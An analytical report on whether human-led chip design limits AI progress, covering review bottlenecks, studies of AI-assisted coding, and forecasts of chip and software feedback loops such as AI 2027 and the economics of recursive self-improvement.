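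The formula also assumes that the human work happens in sequence. If two architects can divide 20 weeks of work between them, they might finish in little more than 10. Adding people helps less when one decision depends on another, or when only one person knows enough to make a decision.

Waiting for engineers can delay a project far more than the work they do. Imagine that an agent has to stop 40 times during a project to ask an engineer a question. Each answer takes ten minutes to write but arrives two working days later. The engineer spends less than one day writing answers, yet the project loses 80 working days, or about four months. Shrikar Nag, whose start-up Tymeline sells agents for coordinating chip projects, says in WFTV's *AI agents take on coordination work in chip development* that even well-run projects can rely on information that is one or two weeks old, because managers review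 progress that rarely. His agents are meant to follow up on late tasks and propose new schedules, but they can't approve a tape-out or order another round of manufacturing. Nobody has independently measured how much time they save.

AI can also improve a chip without bringing its release forward. OpenAI's models rewrote circuits in AMD's next flagship GPU and improved their power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and kept others for future versions. OpenAI doesn't claim that the GPU will go on sale any sooner, so measuring progress by release date would show no speedup.

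### More candidates, more reviewing

When AI makes designs faster to produce, a team will probably ask for more of them. Suppose engineers used to spend ten weeks on a design and one week reviewing it. If AI cuts the design time to one week, the job takes two weeks instead of 11, a speedup of 5.5 times. If the AI produces five designs in parallel and one reviewer spends a week on each, the job takes six weeks and the speedup falls to 1.8. If software can reliably reject three of the five before the review, the job takes three weeks and the speedup is 3.7.

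The slower versions may still be the best choice, because the best of five designs is likely to be better than a single design. But the human share has grown, even though the AI is just as capable as before. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it assumes that the amount of human work stays the same.

Cognichip, a start-up that trains models for chip design, already works in roughly this way. Its product chief, Stelios Diamantidis, says in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* that the system develops and evaluates several architectures and that engineers then select one. He says the system verifies its own work, so designers don't have to become checkers. If its checks are good, engineers would have little extra reviewing to do, though they still have to compare the candidates. The claim that design times fall from months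 to days comes from the company itself.

### What happened when programmers got faster

Software teams have gone further with AI than chip teams. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from a baseline of 21.2 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Part of that rise may have had other causes, and the paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied the number by 1.46.

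The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The company coped mostly by reviewing less by hand:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
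| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed the same, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that measure would miss slower damage. Human review declined naturally, which is worrying for a chip team because a missed fault can require a respin.

He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, because the company was keen on AI and put no limit on spending. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in coding projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, too small a gain to rule out chance. Most commercial chips build on earlier designs, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

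Less review also occurs outside this company, though the pattern is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed what. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed stronger signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents that automate such work were in use.

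In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how AI tools affected the code developers wrote and the products they released. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. These developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. In four app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

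Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with further human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for the effort of reviewing and releasing it. If AI output at one stage becomes unlimited, output at the next rises by a factor of at most:

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

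Here σ is the elasticity, and θ measures how strongly the next stage responds to more input. If θ = 0.8, the first 1% increase in code raises output by about 0.8%. If σ is also 0.25, the exponent is −1/3, and even unlimited code raises output to only 1.7 times its starting level.

Amdahl's law with a loosely comparable human share of 0.2 allows a speedup of 5. The difference arises because, under Amdahl's law, people who no longer write code can spend their time on the remaining human work, while this model holds the effort at later stages fixed. Real teams fall in between, because a chip designer who no longer writes RTL can help with verification but can't easily do the work of the architect or the packaging specialist.

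Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software, and the results for chip projects could be better or worse. Manufacturing and respins make the last stages of a chip project slower than a software release, but chip engineers have stronger automatic checks for some kinds of change. OpenAI used Synopsys tools to verify that each rewritten AMD circuit still behaved like the original, so people should have much less to review than in an ordinary pull request.

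### Measurements from chip teams

No comparable study of chip teams seems to exist. Participants in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey most often reported higher productivity and faster debugging as the benefits of AI in verification, but those are their own impressions. The company advises teams to start measuring results such as how long they take to find the cause of a fault.

Such a study would be hard to do well. He and colleagues could compare 196,212 pull requests over 28 months, but a chip company might tape out only a handful of designs in that time, each for a different purpose. A fair comparison would need similar chips from before and after the company adopted AI, with records of the hours people worked, tape-out and first-sale dates, and the number of respins. By the time the second chip went on sale, the models that helped design it would be a year or more out of date.

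## What human-led chip innovation means for the pace of AI progress

AI models can help design better chips, which may then help train more capable models. This cycle is the chip technology feedback loop. If people have to supply the main ideas for every new chip, part of the loop runs at human speed. How much this slows AI progress depends on how strong the loop would otherwise be and whether AI developers need it.

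### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development. It measures the room for growth in effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for a result doubles effective compute.

| Loop | Work that AI would do | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
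|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | All research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 10⁵ times on Earth |

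Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects AI to take over software research first. AI companies own the code and records needed to train AI to replace their own researchers, and software research gives them the quickest results. Knowledge of chips mostly belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on through apprenticeship. Their tasks also vary more, and it is harder to give an AI model automatic feedback when an experiment needs real hardware.

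The point about other companies has weakened since March 2025, because OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño. The point about feedback applies to only some of the work. Forethought's chip technology loop includes both circuit design at Nvidia and research at ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. Since simulators can score new circuits but not new transistors, AI will probably take over chip research one part at a time, and it could replace human designers in the middle of the process long before it replaces them at either end.

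### How much does more research buy?

Forethought's 65% depends on *r*, which *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines as the number of times output doubles when accumulated research effort doubles. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, because doubling the effort more than doubles the computing available for further AI research, and more time if *r* is below 1.

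For chips, the output is computing per dollar. Davidson and his co-authors reach their estimate in five steps:

1. Davidson's earlier model of AI progress suggests that *r* has recently been about 5. That is, computing per dollar doubles five times for each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research.
2. Those inputs include equipment as well as thinking. If thinking makes up 60% of them, more thinking alone gives an *r* of about 3.
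3. Better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies of them. This might double *r*, to about 6.
4. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so *r* should fall over time, perhaps to 4.
5. Some experts think that today's chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. That justifies a further cut of unstated size, which still leaves *r* "comfortably above 1".

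The third step relies on a single estimate of how much a model improves with larger training runs. Without that estimate, the fourth step would give about 2, so the conclusion would still hold. The second step is less certain, because multiplying by 60% assumes that extra thinking stays useful no matter how little equipment is added. If AI supplied a hundred times as much thinking but the factories ran no more test wafers, most of the new AI researchers would be waiting for results.

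The 65% is a judgement that Davidson and colleagues offer only "very roughly". It leaves out regulation and other human bottlenecks, and it applies only once AI does all the thinking in hardware research, so it doesn't estimate how fast the loop would run while people still lead that research.

Forethought thinks that chips of the present kind could improve about a hundredfold. A further 10,000-fold improvement, for a millionfold in total, would take technology close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. By Forethought's conversion, the whole millionfold gain would equal about two jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the first hundredfold would equal less than one. The first hundredfold is much better supported than the rest, which would need the kind of radical new device that many designers say only people will invent.

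### Why research can get harder and still pay well

A well-known study of research productivity seems to contradict such a high *r*. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, puts the fall in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8% a year.

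The two findings measure different things. Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Density kept growing at the same rate while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. By contrast, *r* compares how fast the technology grew with how fast the effort grew.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of *r*. An 18-fold change at 6.8% a year takes a little over 40 years. In 42 years, a density that doubles every two years doubles 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Density therefore doubled five times for each doubling of effort, the same ratio Davidson found for computing per dollar.

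So ideas can get harder to find while extra research effort still produces large gains. Even with an *r* of 5, a research team of fixed size would make slower and slower progress. The industry kept up its pace by increasing research effort by about 7% a year, mostly by employing more people. The number of AI models doing research could grow much faster, because every improvement in chips lets a company run more of them for the same money.

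### What a limit on human judgement does

A simple formula shows how much the limit matters:

growth rate of chip technology = *r* × (current research effort ÷ accumulated effort)

If *r* is 5 and effort has grown by 7% a year for a long time, all past effort adds up to about 14 times the current year's (1/0.07 ≈ 14). Chips then improve at a rate of 5 × 1/14 ≈ 0.36 a year, so their quality doubles about every two years.

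Suppose AI takes over everything except the human judgement, which made up a fifth of the work. By Amdahl's law, effort can then rise at most fivefold. If it does so immediately and stays there, the rate of progress jumps to 5 × 5/14 = 1.79, five times its original value. But accumulated effort then grows by 5 units a year. After 2.8 years it has doubled to 28, and progress is only 2.5 times its original pace. After 11.2 years it reaches 70, and progress is back to its original pace. Progress would keep slowing unless the supply of human judgement also grew.

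If AI can replace the judgement too, effort doesn't have to stop at 5. Suppose it doubles whenever chip quality doubles, because the same budget then runs twice as many AI researchers. Here are the months that each doubling of chip quality would take:

| Doubling | No AI, effort grows 7% a year | Effort stuck at five times | Effort rises with chip quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
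| Second | 23 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Third | 23 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 23 | 7.6 | 0.7 |

Each doubling takes longer than the one before when human judgement is a limit, but removing that limit would make each doubling faster than the last for any *r* above 1.

Even if the need for human researchers prevented a runaway acceleration, chips would become 100 times better in about four years instead of 13. That is all the improvement Forethought estimates is possible with the present kind of technology. People could stay central to chip innovation throughout those four years, and AI developers would still see hardware improve far faster than it ever has.

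A fivefold rise may be too high. In Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), people interviewed about chip design expected an AI designer that thinks 100 times as fast as a human to make hardware progress only two to four times as fast over the next year. Even a perfect GPU design, if it arrived within two years, would make progress 4 to 14 times as fast. These are guesses about a system that nobody had built, but they suggest that much of the delay comes from something other than the designer's thinking.

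### Factories, lithography machines and test wafers

The last column of the table ends with a doubling in about three weeks, which is impossible with anything like today's factories. The formula assumes a better chip is available as soon as someone thinks of it. In practice, a chip takes about a year to get from tape-out to volume production. The loop can therefore run about once a year at most, even with an AI designer, though an AI designer could still make a larger improvement in each cycle.

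An engineer who develops AI models for one of Samsung's American chip factories has estimated how much AI could speed up manufacturing. If AI did all office work at ten times human speed, the engineer thinks, manufacturing capacity would grow only 20 to 30% faster over the next two or three years. For advanced chips, growth of 14% a year would become 16.8 to 18.2%. After three years, the world would have just 8 to 11% more capacity than it would have had anyway. The engineer gives three main reasons:

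- **Factories.** A leading-edge factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Better planning might save three to six months, but concrete still has to harden and crews have to install the equipment in order.
- **Lithography machines.** Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features. Each costs about $300 million and arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. ASML can't expand quickly unless the makers of its specialised parts do too.
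- **Test wafers.** A wafer goes through thousands of steps that affect one another, so a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Nobody can simulate all of this accurately. Engineers have to process real wafers, study the defects, adjust the settings and try again. One run can take months, and leading factories have typically needed a year or two to get a new process working well.

The engineer is fairly confident about these obstacles but calls the 20 to 30% figure a guess. That figure also covers a much shorter period than Forethought's 80% figure for the chip production loop, which assumes that robots can eventually do all the physical work. The engineer doubts that robots would add much soon, because advanced factories already run automatically except for maintenance and repairs.

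It matters more to chip designers that the estimate covers the number of chips, not their quality. A better architecture gets more computing out of the same wafers. If capacity for advanced chips grows by at most 18% a year, a design that does twice as much work per wafer adds as much computing as about four years of factory growth. Slow factory growth therefore makes good architectural judgement more valuable but, like costly respins, isn't evidence that the judgement has to be human.

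### Can AI improve without new chips?

Developers can also get more out of the chips they already have, without designing new ones. In one test that Clark describes, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speedup. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so developers can't expect such gains from a program that experts have already tuned.

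AI 2027, a widely read scenario about superhuman AI, is built on this possibility. The forecast behind it, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), assumes no increase in the computing used to train models, because developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity.

The forecast starts with a superhuman coder, an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the best human. It ends with superintelligence, which is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would need for each step, then how much AI would speed them up:

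| Step | Human researchers alone, same chips | Speedup from AI during the step | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | Rises from 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| To a superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | Rises from 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | Rises from 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

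These figures are medians, and all the steps together take about a year. The estimates are very uncertain. For the last step, the 80% range for human researchers alone is 2.4 years to a million years.

The first row is much like a chip project led by people. Human scientists still choose the experiments, so coding that is at least 30 times as fast makes research only 5 times as fast. Progress then accelerates because AI learns to choose experiments too. If AI took ten years to acquire that judgement, the forecast would fail for much the same reason as a chip loop that depends on human architects.

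Kokotajlo and Lifland answer the objection from Amdahl's law. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments, and AI can't speed up that half. Research could still go more than twice as fast if AI chose much better experiments. The same is true of chips, since a better architecture can double the gain from a project that takes just as long. But the argument assumes an AI with better judgement than people have, so it doesn't show that progress would be fast while people still make the decisions.

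The number of existing chips also limits software research, because researchers need them for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a research team with a tenth of its computing would work at 40% of its former speed. If every researcher thought 30 times as fast, each would have a thirtieth as much computing per hour of thought, and research would go about 7 times as fast instead of 30. Their guess is based on two informal polls, and only six people answered the one about having less computing. If it is roughly right, software research would benefit greatly from more chips, even if they were all copies of an existing design.

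Better chips currently account for a fairly small part of AI progress. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, better chips contribute half a doubling a year. The rest comes from better software and spending on more chips. If chips improved five times as fast, the total would rise to 5.3 doublings a year, so AI progress would be about 60% faster at first.

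Better chips would account for a larger share of AI progress if companies stopped increasing their spending. Software efficiency triples each year (1.6 doublings) and better chips add 0.5 doublings, so the total would be 2.1. Making chip progress five times faster would then roughly double the pace of AI progress. Human leadership in chip design would therefore matter more in a slow transition to advanced AI than in a fast one.

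Lifland now thinks a slower transition is quite plausible. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, he gives a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten. A transition of one or two years would mostly use chips that people had already designed. One that lasted ten years would include several new generations of chips, and who designs them would affect how the transition turned out.

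### What each forecast assumes about hardware research

Other forecasts differ in how they treat the people who work on hardware. Davidson's earlier model (2023) includes hardware research and has AI take over work from people gradually. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, builds on that model. In GATE, hardware and software each improve through their own research, while supply chains and the difficulty of removing heat limit the growth of computing. Users can vary the rates of progress, so someone who expects people to remain central to chip design could choose a slower rate for hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that neither model's creators claim it accurately predicts what happens around full automation, when the human role would matter most.

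Clark gives at least a 60% chance that an AI system will build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't cover chips, and his evidence is about software, such as coding, reproducing published research and adapting small language models. He also expects fast digital work to be delayed wherever it depends on the physical world. If a chip project takes 30 months, one that began in October 2026 wouldn't reach volume production until April 2029. If Clark is right about 2028, the first AI system to build its successor will almost certainly run on chips whose development was led by people.

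| Forecast | Main result | Human work on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 65% chance that the chip loop accelerates by itself, 75% together with software | None, since AI does all the research |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | About a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Makes no difference, since training compute stays the same |
| Davidson's earlier model | 65% chance of a takeoff from software alone after full automation | AI replaces it gradually |
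| *GATE* | A range of scenarios | Hardware has its own research, at a pace the user can vary |
| Clark | At least 60% chance of AI research without people by the end of 2028 | Could continue |

A more recent study finds that the software loop isn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI capabilities could accelerate without any growth in human labour or training compute. They multiply three numbers, and the answer is yes if the product exceeds 1:

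- **The return to research** compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives 1.
- **The response of research to capability** measures how much more research gets done when models improve. They estimate it at about 0.09, meaning that one more point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities makes AI research about 9% more productive.
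- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5, on a scale based on the same index.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6, so each round of improvement leads to a smaller one. The second number would have to reach about 0.15 for the loop to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. The first number, the return on research effort, is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than software efficiency, the return is below 1 and the loop is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

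Two of the researchers call these estimates "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They add that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The basic calculation holds computing fixed, so it excludes better chips. A rough extension suggests that the threshold is lower for chip research than for software. Davidson and colleagues' *r* for thinking alone is about 3, compared with a return of 1 for software. If extra computing improves capabilities as much as extra efficiency does, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the condition for the chip loop is that 3 × *x* × 6.5 exceeds 1, where *x* is the response of hardware research to AI capability. *x* would then have to be only about 0.05, meaning that one more point on the index would have to make hardware research 5% more productive, instead of the 15% needed for software.

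Nobody seems to have measured *x* for chip researchers. It also needs to stay above 0.05 as models improve, and the need for human judgement could prevent that. If people must do a fifth of the work, *x* may be high while AI takes over the other four-fifths, but it falls towards zero as effort approaches the fivefold limit. Better models would then add almost nothing to hardware research until they could also help choose the architecture.
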